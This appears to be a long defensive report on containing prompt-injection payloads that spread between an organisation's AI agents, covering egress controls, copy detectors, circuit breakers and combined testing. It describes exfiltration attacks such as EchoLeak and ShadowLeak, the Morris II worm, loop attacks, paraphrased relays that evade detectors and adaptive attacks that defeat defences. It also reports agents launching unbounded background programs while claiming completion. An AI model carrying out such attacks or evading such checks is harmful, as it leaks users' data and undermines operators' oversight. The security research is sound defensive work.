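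Reddy and Gujral (2025) recount in *EchoLeak* that Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, reported the flaw in January 2025, and that Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. The demonstration is evidence that layered safeguards can fail together in a real product, but it involved only one assistant, so it is not evidence of spread between agents.

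Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping outside emails apart from internal documents in the model's context. They report that Microsoft added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some settings, but some of those messages contain information that employees need.

### Egress controls from least to most strict

| Control | What it stops | Cost to useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Link checking | Automatic requests to unrecognised addresses | Warnings on new or private pages |
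| Allowed-domain list | Requests to unlisted sites | Agents cannot use unlisted sources |
| Fetching proxy | Direct contact between agents and websites | Delays, outdated copies and broken logins |
| Recipient limits | Messages to unlisted people or accounts | New customers and suppliers have to wait |
| Approval for new destinations | Contact that nobody has reviewed | Staff time |
| No network | All outside requests | No live information |

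OpenAI checks links against an index of public pages, which a separate crawler builds without access to users' data. If the index contains the exact address, the agent can open it automatically. Otherwise the agent has to look elsewhere or the user gets a warning. An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. The check protects against leaks through the address, but not against false or hostile text on the page, such as a false price.

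Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that some data can also still leak, because the choice of public pages can carry information. A choice among n addresses carries at most log₂ n bits. For 1,000 addresses that is about 10 bits, so a 128-bit key would take at least 13 requests. Embrace The Red suggests storing pages for a few minutes or preventing repeat visits within a session. A cap on requests would limit the leak further.

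An allowed-domain list is stricter because it also excludes public pages on unlisted sites. Lan and colleagues found domain lists and checks on redirects considerably more effective than defences in the prompt. Because a permitted site can redirect an agent to an unlisted one, the software should check every address in the redirect chain against the list. Blocking domain-name lookups (DNS filtering) does not stop an agent from connecting directly to a numerical address.

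A shorter list of allowed sites stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. OpenAI warns that very strict lists cause so many false alarms that people may click through warnings without reading them. A short list would hinder the research agent most, because nobody can say in advance which sites it will need. It could be enough for a purchasing agent that uses the same eight suppliers every month.

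A fetching proxy is a server that makes all web requests on the agents' behalf. It can check each redirect, remove unexpected text from addresses and keep a copy of the page. If the agents read that copy, the site's owner cannot change what they see after the check. But the copy may be out of date, which matters for prices, and many sites that require a login will not work properly. The proxy must apply the domain list itself. Otherwise it has the same weakness as in EchoLeak, where a permitted service fetched addresses that the list would have blocked. These benefits follow from how a proxy works, and they need to be measured before an operator relies on them.

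Recipient limits cover email, chat and other ways of sending data to people. They would have prevented the leak of job applicants' details in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, but not EchoLeak, in which no agent sent an email. The firm could let the mail agent reply to existing contacts and require a person to approve messages to new ones.

Asking a person to approve each new destination is more flexible than using a fixed list, provided the request shows what the agent is about to send. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a safeguard called Safe Url, which detects when an agent would pass information from a conversation to a third party. It either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. The operator has to check that every tool requires approval. *Takedown* (2025), a review of coding agents, found one whose built-in web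 tool did not, so an attacker could steal anything in the agent's context, including the contents of open files.

Approval takes time, and people may stop using it. If the firm's agents try 25 new destinations a day and each takes a minute to review, that is 25 minutes a day. One OpenClaw operator complained of spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on command approvals and downgraded the software. Another user found that choosing "always allow" for one harmless command in effect allowed every shell command. An approval should therefore cover a single destination for a limited time. AgentWorm examined 50 published configurations from users' backups and active deployments and found none with shell restrictions or a sandbox, although private configurations may be stricter.

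Removing network access is the simplest control to verify, and Wu and colleagues used it to close the hidden connection between their test runs. The mail and research agents need network access, but the reporting agent probably does not, because it reads documents that the others have already collected.

### Permitted sites, previews and internal messages

Many permitted domains host content from anyone who opens an account. The list in EchoLeak allowed every site on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and Ravia found a second way to send data out through a SharePoint site that an attacker could create. This route was less practical because the employee first had to accept an invitation. Code repositories, shared documents and online forms have the same problem. An operator should permit only the firm's own area of such a service.

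Some requests come from software that the firm does not control. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that chat applications such as Slack and Telegram preview links automatically. If an agent posts a link that contains private data, the preview can send the data before anyone clicks. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram. Turning off previews in channels that agents use removes this route and has few drawbacks.

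An AI provider's servers can also make the request. ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, used a hostile email to make the tool send data from a connected Gmail account to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that such traffic may never appear in the firm's own monitoring. For provider-hosted agents, the firm has to rely on the provider's controls or limit the data it connects to them.

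Messages between the firm's own agents never reach an egress control. The supplier claim can travel from the mail agent to the monthly report without any outside request. With default settings, AgentWorm succeeded in 59% of trials that used direct messages, and blocking the web would leave that route open. Internal messages can also bypass a network restriction. If a payload causes the reporting agent to send customer data to the research agent, the research agent can put that data in a web address. Labels enforced by code can prevent this, but only if they stay with the data as it moves between agents.

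Limiting which agents can message each other also lowers R. At AgentWorm's overall success rate of 63%, R drops below 1 when agents have fewer than about 1.6 contacts on average. This limit works only if the firm also cleans up affected agents. In the researchers' model of 40,000 agents with one contact each, the attack died out with frequent clean-up but eventually reached every agent when none recovered, because affected agents kept getting new chances to spread it.

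The firm can test its outgoing controls by running a server that the agents' software treats as an outside site. The tester plants links to this server that contain a harmless marker, then tries each route separately: the web tool, a shell command, an image in a reply, a chat preview and a redirect from a permitted site. The tester should record whether the marker reaches the server, because the agents' replies can look normal either way. The tester should also have an agent without network access send the marker to an agent with access. Replaying an ordinary week's requests through the controls shows how many legitimate ones they would block.

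## Detecting copied messages and stopping loops

Egress controls do not cover messages between the firm's own agents, but the firm's software can count those messages, compare them and add up their cost. It can do this without judging what a message means or whether it is harmful.

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts an agent or message channel when repetition, volume or cost passes a limit. A method of training language models has the same name, so buyers who are told that a model has circuit breakers should ask which kind is meant. The training method alters a model's internal processing so that the model stops when it begins to produce harmful output. It is therefore a refusal-based defence and does not react to benign-looking messages such as a false price or a polite refusal.

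### Morris II and its guardrail

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes Morris II, a worm built to spread between email assistants in a laboratory. Each assistant stored incoming emails in a searchable database. When its user wrote or answered an email, the assistant retrieved similar emails and gave them to a model as background. If one of them carried the worm, the model could copy the worm's text into the new email, along with private details from other emails. The recipient's assistant then stored that email and could spread the worm in the same way.

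The researchers tested this on the mailboxes of 20 Enron employees, each containing 100 emails. When the software supplied 20 emails as background, about one in five replies and expanded drafts carried both the worm and private data. An assistant that helped write ten emails to different people would therefore affect about two new assistants. The worm was openly hostile and the models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how benign-looking payloads spread today.

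The guardrail is more relevant here because it checks for copying instead of harm. It compares each email the model writes with every email the model received, using three measures of overlap. BLEU counts shared sequences of words, ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and METEOR also matches variants of a word. A small classifier takes the highest score on each measure and decides whether to raise an alarm, without calling a language model again.

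At the threshold that caught every copy, the guardrail had a false positive rate of 0.015, or one false alarm in about 66 emails. Cohen and colleagues then tested it on worms and emails that were not in its training data.

| Test set | Copies caught, default threshold | Ordinary emails flagged, default threshold | Ordinary emails flagged when every copy is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original worm and emails | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
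| Worm that changes the writing style | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Worm that adds a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Worm that adds advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Worms with other jailbreak wording | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Original worm, Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

The default threshold worked well on new worms, but catching the last few copies usually meant flagging half or more of the ordinary emails. Changing the mailbox also increased false alarms more than any change of worm did, so a firm should measure the false positive rate on its own messages. The researchers did not test adaptive attacks and acknowledge that the guardrail might be vulnerable to them.

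### Paraphrase and legitimate forwarding

Copy detection can miss a payload that has been reworded but still works, and it can flag a legitimate message that was copied on request. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested both cases on DonkeyRail, a later public version of the guardrail.

In the test, three agents passed emails along a chain. The planted instruction was for each agent to do a harmless sum with a new ticket number and pass the procedure on. An output counted as a working relay only if each of the next two agents did the sum with its own number, so repeating an old answer was not enough. The test used 72 versions of the instruction, including paraphrases and changes of format.

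With GPT-6 Luna, 19 of the 72 versions worked. DonkeyRail caught 11 of these and missed 8. One of the missed outputs scored 0.013, below the alarm threshold of 0.5, yet both later agents carried out its instruction. With GPT-6.1 Sol, no version worked, so those runs provide no evidence about detection.

Xiao also gave each model 192 legitimate tasks, a quarter of each type in the next table.

| Legitimate task | Luna replies flagged | Sol replies flagged |
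|---|---|---|
| Ordinary acknowledgement | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Paraphrase | 2 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Word-for-word quotation | 37 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Reuse of a template | 31 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

Luna's figures for quotation and templates are lower partly because it often failed to reproduce the whole text. DonkeyRail flagged every reply that reproduced all of it, 30 from Luna and 93 from Sol. Luna completed 122 tasks and Sol 188, but blocking every flagged reply would have left only 90 and 93. Half the tasks required copying, so the overall false positive rates (36% and 51%) would not apply to a mailbox where copying is rare.

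Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. Xiao set it high enough to produce no false alarms on one set of legitimate replies, but on a set with new templates the detector flagged 15 of Luna's 192 legitimate replies and caught only one of the 19 working relays. In an earlier run, ignoring quoted and marked-off text reduced detections from seven to none and left all 128 false alarms in place.

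Both errors would occur in the six-agent firm. The mail agent's summary may share little wording with the supplier email, and the line in the monthly report may share even less. A battery recall notice, however, should reach every agent unchanged. The firm could exempt messages that a verified manager has asked agents to copy, but it would need a reliable record of who sent the request. High overlap alone therefore justifies checking a message's origin but not deleting the message.

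### Agents that repeat themselves

A loop can do damage without spreading to another agent. *Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) studied instructions that made agents repeat an action until they reached their maximum number of steps. In 144 simulated test cases, the failure rate of agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 15.3% to 59.4%. It rose from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude 2.

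In those tests, the instruction was part of the user's own request. Instructions in outside content caused loops less often. A working email agent looped in 90% of cases when the instruction came from the user and in 20% when it came in an email. A spreadsheet agent looped in 85% of cases when the instruction came from the user and in none when it came in a file.

The researchers then used an agent they controlled to disrupt another. The loop attack succeeded in 30% of cases between email agents and in 80% when a spreadsheet agent sent its results to an email agent. The spreadsheet agent had resisted hostile files, so an agent that resists an attack may still pass it to a weaker one. These tests covered a single hop and don't show whether a loop would continue through a network.

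Asking the model to check the instruction hardly helped. When asked whether an instruction was harmful or broke policy, the model detected 90% of directly harmful instructions but none of the loops. When Zhang and colleagues asked about deliberate malfunction instead, it detected 20% of loops if it saw the whole request and none if it saw only the attack. These are old models, but the result makes it seem less likely that naming the type of damage is enough, as it might be with CORBA.

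A step limit ends such a loop and saves money, but it leaves the task unfinished. Someone still has to find the instruction and rerun the task.

More recent evidence comes from Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to make agents fail in a live laboratory system. The agents ran on OpenClaw and had email, chat, lasting memory and permission to run programs. The researchers made four attempts to start a loop:

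- They asked an agent to watch its files until nothing changed. It stopped after about three minutes.
- They asked it to keep updating a file while checking that same file. The agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
- They asked two agents to compare notes. One mistook its own messages for those of a twin, then resolved the confusion after about six minutes.
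- They told two agents to answer each other and add a follow-up question each time. The exchange lasted about an hour, until the agents stopped their own scheduled jobs.

The researchers call the use of computing resources disproportionate but don't quantify it in their account of these attempts. The agents also had wider permissions than OpenClaw recommends. The study therefore shows that such loops happen, but not how often they happen or how much computing they use.

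A message counter would have missed the two background programs because they ran without sending messages, so the firm should also limit how long programs and scheduled jobs may run. Loops can start without an attacker. One agent given an ordinary instruction to check email and reply answered the same messages repeatedly until its instructions restricted it to unread ones.

People can mistake normal activity for a loop. Before these attempts, an owner saw two agents replying to each other and shut one down, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. Message logs should therefore record which messages followed a person's request.

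### Choosing the limits

Several systems already limit single agents or single runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits, budgets and recursion limits. LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets developers cap the number of iterations, and OpenAI's agent software raises an error when an agent exceeds its turn limit. Microsoft's Agent Framework has included a limit on repeated function calls within a request since July 2026, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026).

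A payload can pass through six agents without exceeding any of these limits, because each agent may need only one turn. Limiting spread requires counts that follow content from agent to agent. The values below are untested starting points for the six-agent firm.

| Setting | Starting value | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hop limit | 4 onward transmissions | Content that loses its hop count in storage |
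| Repeated content | Nearly the same text from 3 agents in a day | Paraphrases |
| Message rate | The level passed in 1 of 1,000 ordinary hours | Slow spread |
| Token budget | Twice the largest ordinary task | Short messages with serious effects |
| Refusal streak | 3 refusals in a row on one topic | Vague answers |

To enforce a **hop limit**, the software attaches a count to each message. When an agent writes a new message, the software takes the highest count among the texts the agent has read for that task and adds one. If the count reaches the limit, the software holds the message for a person to review. A conversation between two agents would use one hop per message, so direct replies need a separate allowance.

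Suppose each agent may send three onward messages for each message it receives. With a hop limit of four, the maximum number of deliveries is

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120

If each agent sends m onward messages and the limit is H hops, the maximum number of messages is m + m² + … + m^H. When m = 3, the maximum is 39 with a three-hop limit, 120 with four hops and 363 with five.

This limits traffic more effectively than it limits the number of affected agents. In the six-agent firm, the first three deliveries could reach three of the five colleagues, and the next nine could reach the other two. A limit of one hop would protect those two, but it would also stop legitimate supplier news from reaching the monthly report through the purchasing agent.

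The limit is more useful in a large network. If each delivery has a 55% chance of affecting a new agent, R is 3 × 0.55 = 1.65, and an average of about 16 agents are affected within four hops. Without a limit, the number would keep growing. If the chance is 25%, R is 0.75, and the limit lowers the average only from three to about two. These calculations assume that every delivery goes to a different agent, and they leave out the document store. One file there can reach many readers, so the software has to count each reading as a delivery.

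The guardrail for Morris II compares one agent's input with its output. A firm can also compare messages across agents and count how many agents have sent nearly the same text. This should produce fewer false alarms when one agent reuses a template, but a recall notice forwarded by many agents would still trigger one.

**Message rate.** Six agents working around the clock produce 1,008 agent-hours a week. A limit that ordinary traffic exceeds in one agent-hour in 1,000 therefore causes about one false alarm a week. The firm should set the limit separately for each agent, because a mail agent normally sends more than a scheduling agent.

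**Token budget.** A message limit controls cost only loosely, because agents often reread the whole conversation before each reply. If each message adds 500 tokens, n messages require the agents to read about

500 × n × (n + 1) / 2

tokens. Ten messages need 27,500 tokens and 120 messages need 3.63 million, so twelve times as many messages cost 132 times as much. A token budget would stop that exchange much earlier than an hourly message limit might.

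**Refusal streak.** If the purchasing agent normally declines 5% of questions, each independently, the chance that it declines three given questions in a row is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. A streak is therefore a stronger signal than a small rise in the overall refusal rate. The breaker should send the questions to a person, because halting the agent would only add to the refusals.

The timing of limit checks also matters. *CypherMAS* (2026), which tests how reliably agents route messages, capped each run at 2,048 send commands but checked the total only at the start of a round. Agents working at the same time could exceed the cap before the next check, although the software never delivered the extra messages. A firm that needs a strict limit should check before each delivery.

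### What happens after a breaker trips

The response can be narrower than a complete shutdown. In *MANTA* (2026), an agent can't use any tools for the rest of a stage after the same tool fails three times in a row, or twice for a search tool. The system then drops that agent's contribution and lets the others continue. *POIROT* (2026) allows each agent eight model calls and then tells it to answer immediately. This prevents an endless discussion, but it would be a poor choice for an order or payment, because an agent that has run out of calls may still lack the facts.

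The firm should hold messages instead of deleting them, so that it doesn't lose a real recall. Only a named person should be able to reset the breaker, and agents should have no access to its counters or limits.

Whoever resets the breaker should find the cause before restarting the channel. Many ordinary software breakers retry automatically after a wait, which is sensible when a server has briefly failed. But if a payload is still in the document store, a retry gives it another chance to spread. The person resetting the breaker should not be the owner of the delayed task, who has a reason to restart the channel quickly.

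### The missing test

A search found no controlled tests from 2025 or 2026 of breakers against content spreading between agents. The nearest result was *From Spark to Fire* (2026), on errors that spread when agents work together. Its defence returns a message to the sender if some of the claims fail a check, up to a limited number of retries. After that, a breaker removes claims that keep failing and forwards doubtful ones with a warning tag. The breaker is meant to prevent an endless exchange between sender and checker. Because it works alongside the checks, the study does not isolate its effect on spread.

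The looping experiments don't show how well breakers work. *Breaking Agents* used step limits in its setup but did not compare different values. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agents ended the hour-long exchange themselves. The main argument for breakers is therefore that a correctly enforced limit necessarily caps the number of messages or tokens. Nobody has shown how many agents such a limit would protect or how much legitimate work it would interrupt.

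### Slow spread

A payload can spread widely without producing a burst of messages. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a later version of the Morris II work, reports that each email client compromised 20 new ones within the first one to three days. Over three days, that is one new client about every 3.6 hours, which an hourly message limit would be unlikely to catch.

Even slower spread can matter. If each affected agent sends just one extra message a day, which affects one new agent, and none recovers, the number affected grows from one to more than 1,000 in ten days. A longer counting period would help expose this, but it would also include more legitimate templates and repeated notices.

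A hop limit does not depend on how fast a message spreads, as long as the count is stored with the content. If the purchasing agent saves the supplier claim without its count and uses it a week later, the count restarts at zero. But if the count is kept, more ordinary documents reach the limit over time and people have to clear them, which is also a drawback of strict provenance labels.

The firm should enforce limits in its own messaging software, since a model provider's limits may not cover every sender. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that breaks into computers through software flaws. CleverHans, a site for research on machine-learning security, points out that this worm runs its own model, so commercial providers' rate limits do not affect it. The worm spreads differently from the supplier claim, but an outside agent running its own model would also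 escape those limits.

### Tripping the breaker on purpose

An attacker may be able to stop the firm's agents without a payload that spreads. If forty identical emails make a breaker halt the mail agent, no customer or supplier can reach it. Xiao warns of a similar weakness in other safety mechanisms, where planted content triggers warnings that make agents abandon legitimate tasks.

Narrow limits reduce this risk. The firm can give each outside sender a separate message allowance and hold only that sender's messages once the allowance runs out. An attacker can use many addresses, so unknown senders also need a shared allowance that leaves capacity for existing contacts. Recalls and urgent corrections need a reserved channel open only to verified senders, with its own limit in case an attacker takes over a verified account.

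Holding fewer messages gives a payload more chances to spread. A breaker that stops only one sender may leave copies moving between internal agents, but stopping all internal messages also blocks the warning about the attack. The firm could first halt the affected conversation, then halt more channels only if copies appear elsewhere.

To choose the settings, the firm can replay a month of ordinary messages, including its busiest day and a recall, and count how many messages each limit would hold. It can then run three harmless tests in an isolated copy of the system: a marker that two agents keep returning to each other, a marker that moves once a day, and a burst of identical emails from one outside address. The tester records how many agents each marker reaches before the breaker trips and how many messages from other senders still arrive on time during the burst.

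## Combining the controls and testing the result

Every control misses some payloads, so the firm has to combine several. The next table shows the evidence on each control used alone. "Measured" means a study tested the control, or a similar one, against that kind of payload. "Argued" means the effect follows from how the control works. "Untested" means no test was found, though one may exist, and the likely effect is unclear.

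| Control | Refusal | Looping instruction | False fact | Link | Self-spreading instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm filter | Measured: misses it | Measured: mostly misses it | Measured: misses it | Measured: mostly misses it | Measured: mostly misses it |
| Warning | Measured: mixed | Argued: helps if the loop asks for copies | Measured: helps with labelled text | Measured: little effect | Measured: strong in one study, partial in others |
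| Provenance | Argued: can send it to a person | Argued: can block unauthorised senders | Measured: helps, but holds back genuine news | Argued: can keep data out of addresses | Measured: weak if only the model reads the tag |
| Memory quarantine | Untested | Untested | Measured: depends on the check | Argued: misses later changes to the page | Measured: blocked every attack in one small test |
| Egress control | Argued: no effect once inside | Argued: no effect once inside | Argued: no effect once inside | Measured: strong | Argued: helps if the payload needs an outside site |
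| Breaker | Argued: catches streaks | Argued: caps the cost | Untested | Argued: caps the number of requests | Untested |

Some of these labels are judgement calls. CORBA counts in two columns of the harm filter row because its payload both loops and spreads. The survey *From Thinker to Society* (2026) also describes such attacks as hard to prevent through safety training, because innocuous-looking instructions often trigger them.

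The breaker's effect on loops remains rated "argued" despite a related test. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) sent 17 fixed attacks to simulated chat services. A filter for suspicious phrases did not prevent excessive use of computing, but limits on budget and request rate did. Rewording the attacks lowered the filter's blocking rate by 15 to 25 percentage points but did not affect the limits. The services were small programs with no agents behind them, so the test is evidence that limits withstand rewording, but not that they contain a loop between agents.

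### Two controls and the reproduction number

Suppose each affected agent meets four new agents (k = 4) and passes the payload on half the time (p = 0.5), so R is 2. A filter that stops 25% of transmissions lowers R to 1.5, and the payload keeps spreading. Now suppose the firm uses two controls that each stop 30%:

- If they fail independently, R = 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.98.
- If they fail on the same messages, R = 2 × 0.7 = 1.4.

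When the failures coincide, the second control adds nothing, and neither would a third or a tenth with the same blind spot.

Most pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. If two controls miss shares m₁ and m₂ of messages, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that gets past both is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set out. In the example, both miss rates are 0.7, so the share is 0.49 + 0.21ρ and R is 0.98 + 0.42ρ. R reaches 1 when ρ is only about 0.05.

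Even without overlap, an R of 0.98 leaves little margin. In a large network, one affected agent would lead to an average total of 1/(1 − 0.98), or 50 affected agents. An R of 0.5 is a more sensible target, because the average total would be two.

The calculation also assumes that each control's decisions at different hops are independent, but most filters give the same result when the wording stays the same.

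### How much real controls overlap

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured overlap among five checks that decide whether an agent's action may run. One was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the other four were language models acting as judges. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which the checks should have blocked.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
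|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an effective number of layers,

n = ln J / ln g

where J is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two judges were worth about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules with one judge about 2.1. Judges from different developers did little better than judges from the same one.

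A control's score on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other controls. Yang took each of the four possible groups of three judges and counted the harmful actions that the group missed but an added check caught. In total, adding the rule set caught 86 such actions, and adding a fourth judge caught 22. Extra rules then reduced the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but its total stayed at 86 because the judges already caught nearly everything the new rules caught.

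If the two controls in the example had the same correlation as Yang's typical pair of judges (0.43), R would be 1.16. With the typical correlation between rules and a judge (0.014), R would be 0.99. These figures are only illustrative, because Yang's checks missed far fewer cases than the controls in the example and dealt with harmful actions rather than benign-looking messages.

Yang's result does not justify relying on text-matching rules. The rules missed 52.9% of the actions in a collection they were not written for. On another team's collection, pairs of rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. Nobody redesigned the actions to evade the checks, and Yang's statistical test did not establish that rules and judges are independent.

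Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks on two older open models. On the main model, the attack succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards. A guard classifier reduced this to 3%, another safeguard reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference, so all seven together offered little more protection than the guard classifier alone. A second type of attack, with a much smaller search budget, got past the guard classifier 19% of the time.

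Some of the overlap arises because certain requests are hard for every safeguard to stop, so buying a different product may not help with them. Controlling for how easily each request succeeded against the undefended model removed 71% of the association between safeguards other than the guard.

Overlap between controls reduces the total number of false alarms. Three controls that each wrongly stop 2% of legitimate messages together stop about 6% if their errors are independent, but only 2% if they err on the same messages. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate tests of the controls that their full stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. Separate tests also tended to underestimate how many attacks got through, so a firm has to test the assembled system.

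Combining controls helps more when they depend on different facts. A harm filter and a language-model judge both read the wording of the supplier email, and both are likely to pass it. An order tool that requires confirmation from the component maker would stop the order, even if the email is convincing.

### Defences that left agents easier to hijack

Adding a control can also make things worse. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, tested nine open models in a simulated bank. They combined 16 user tasks with 9 attacker goals, which gave 144 cases, and ran each case with four types of injection:

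- direct instructions in a tool's output
- instructions to ignore earlier instructions
- instructions inside outside content, such as a transaction note
- disguised instructions meant to evade filters

A run counted as a hijack if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use. Without a defence, hijack rates ranged from 82% to 100%. The researchers reported results for six defences on three of the models. Qwen-3-14B is the most informative of the three because the other two models started so close to 100% that their hijack rates could hardly rise.

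| Defence on Qwen-3-14B | Hijack rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81.9% |
| Repeating the user's request after outside text | 83.0% |
| Language-model judge | 83.9% |
| Written warning | 86.3% |
| Keyword filter | 86.5% |
| Paraphrasing outside text | 86.8% |
| Spotlighting | 88.7% |

All six rates are higher than the rate without a defence, but the study gives no margins of error. If the 576 runs were independent, a difference of up to about 4 points could be due to chance. The rise with spotlighting is clearly larger than that, but the first two rises are not. The runs are not fully independent because they share tasks and goals, so the real uncertainty is greater. Zhu and colleagues suggest that some defences distract the model, but they did not isolate the cause.

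The study covers open instructions given to single agents, so it provides no rates for false facts or for spread. The models were also weak at their ordinary work, with Qwen-3-14B completing only 37.5% of user tasks. The study is still good evidence that operators should compare each defence with no defence on their own models. The warning that worked so well for Papadopoulos and colleagues addressed the narrower problem of whether to copy a request.

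Zhu and colleagues propose reading the model's internal activity instead. On Qwen-3-14B, their detector caught 97% of hijacks with a 5% false positive rate, but they trained and tested it on runs from the same four attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed built a similar detector, which distinguished ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well. However, on their main model it blocked none of the prompts that an attacker had adapted to it.

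### Defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, retested twelve defences with attacks redesigned for each one. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original studies had reported rates near zero.

The attack success rate against one model trained to resist injections rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four injection detectors let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. A competition with over 500 participants produced successful attacks in every scenario tested. On a subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time.

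These results apply to a determined attacker with ample computing power and, in the detector tests, access to the detector's score. They don't measure how often ordinary attackers succeed, and detectors can still block unsophisticated attempts, according to the paper. It also reports that attacks still worked against several guardrails combined, although its main experiments tested each defence separately.

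All twelve defences depend on how a model or classifier responds to text, so the results apply most directly to harm filters, warnings and provenance tags that a model reads. The study did not test egress limits, read-only files or message caps, so it does not show how well they withstand an adaptive attacker.

### An acceptance test

The six-agent firm can test its combined controls before deployment as follows.

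1. Build an isolated copy with the same models, prompts, memory software and controls as the live system, and log which model version answers each call. When Yang requested one version, a different one answered 50 of 112 batches, in most cases without any other sign of the change.

2. Replay ordinary work without payloads, once with the controls on and once with them off. The sample should include the busiest day, a battery recall and the legitimate half of the matched message pairs.

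3. Plant five harmless payloads, one for each column of the first table, through every route by which outside text enters. Each payload should only leave a marker. The tester follows the markers for at least three hops, in the normal layout and in one where the first agent can reach only one colleague. In the coding teams that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied, payloads refined in a fully linked team often failed at the second hop of the restricted layout, so results from one layout may not carry over to another.

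4. Remove the planted source, end every session, and restart the agents with only their saved memory. Then give them tasks on the same subject. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) describes a false rule in an agent's memory that kept influencing its behaviour after the attacker had gone.

5. Give a full description of the controls to people who did not build them. Let them revise the harmless payloads after seeing each result, with automated tools as well as by hand, for an agreed number of days.

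6. Repeat the attacks with one control switched off at a time. In Maiorano's test, a rate limit seemed to prevent data leaks, but only because it interrupted the sequence of requests before the leak. A slower attacker might have got through.

The tester should keep separate scores for spread, damage and work done, and never average them. A system that blocks every message has no spread and no damage, but it also does no work. A payload can do serious damage in the first agent it reaches without spreading further.

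| Score | What the tester counts | Result that should block deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | New agents affected by each affected agent | The upper 95% limit on R is 1 or more for any payload |
| Damage | Markers that reach an order, payment, safety decision or outside address without approval | Any case that the firm could not reverse |
| Lost work | Legitimate tasks that the controls stop, delay or spoil | Any lost recall or urgent safety message |

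A false fact needs its own definition of spread, because the agents' job is to pass on news. An agent counts as affected if it states the supplier claim as fact or loses the record of its source, but not if it reports the claim as unconfirmed and keeps that record.

If each agent has four contacts, about 12 independent exposures without a transmission are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that R is below 1, and about 24 are enough to conclude that it is below 0.5. If the payload spreads in 3 of 60 exposures, the upper limit on the chance of transmission is about 12%, so the upper limit on R is again about 0.5. Exposures that reuse the same message and model are not fully independent, so the firm should run more exposures than these minimums.

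One irreversible action is enough to block deployment, because an attacker can reuse a payload that works. A success rate of 1 in 200 during testing could become nearly 200 in 200 afterwards. A system can still pass, even though people defeated every defence in the adaptive study, because the test allows an agent to accept the payload as long as this does not lead to an irreversible action. If testers persuade the purchasing agent but the order tool still waits for confirmation, the system passes the damage part of the test. If the order goes through, the firm can remove the agent's ability to place orders and test again.

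The firm must also decide in advance how to count messages that a control refers to a person. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of harmful actions when referrals counted as stops and 9.8% when they did not. A referral should count as a stop only if someone reviews it before the action takes effect, and the review time should count as lost work. Ordinary delays need not block deployment, but the manager who depends on the work should decide how much delay is acceptable before seeing the results.

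The firm should repeat the test after any change to a model, prompt, tool or control.

### Order of adoption

No known study compares different orders of adoption. The sequences below follow from what each control costs and which other controls it depends on.

A small team should begin by limiting what its agents can do. It can remove network access from agents that don't need it, restrict recipients, and require approval for orders and payments. These limits don't depend on recognising a payload, and they don't produce a stream of alarms that a small team may have no time to review.

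Next, the team can make identity files read-only and add the warning against copying requests. This takes little work and covers the payload against which warnings are best supported by evidence, though the team should check that a recall still gets through. The team can then add turn limits, spending caps and daily memory snapshots to limit the damage from whatever gets past the other controls.

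The team should then record the source of each memory entry, so that a person can check an outside claim before it affects an order. Full information-flow control can wait, since it lowers task completion and needs upkeep. The team can leave a harm filter at its normal setting to catch openly harmful text, because a more sensitive setting would create more false alarms than a few people could handle.

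A large firm has more reason to start with provenance. Its agents belong to many departments, and nobody knows all the routes between them. Memory quarantine, hop limits, exceptions for recalls and clean-up after an incident all need a reliable record of where content came from. Adding that record later would force every department to change its message format again.

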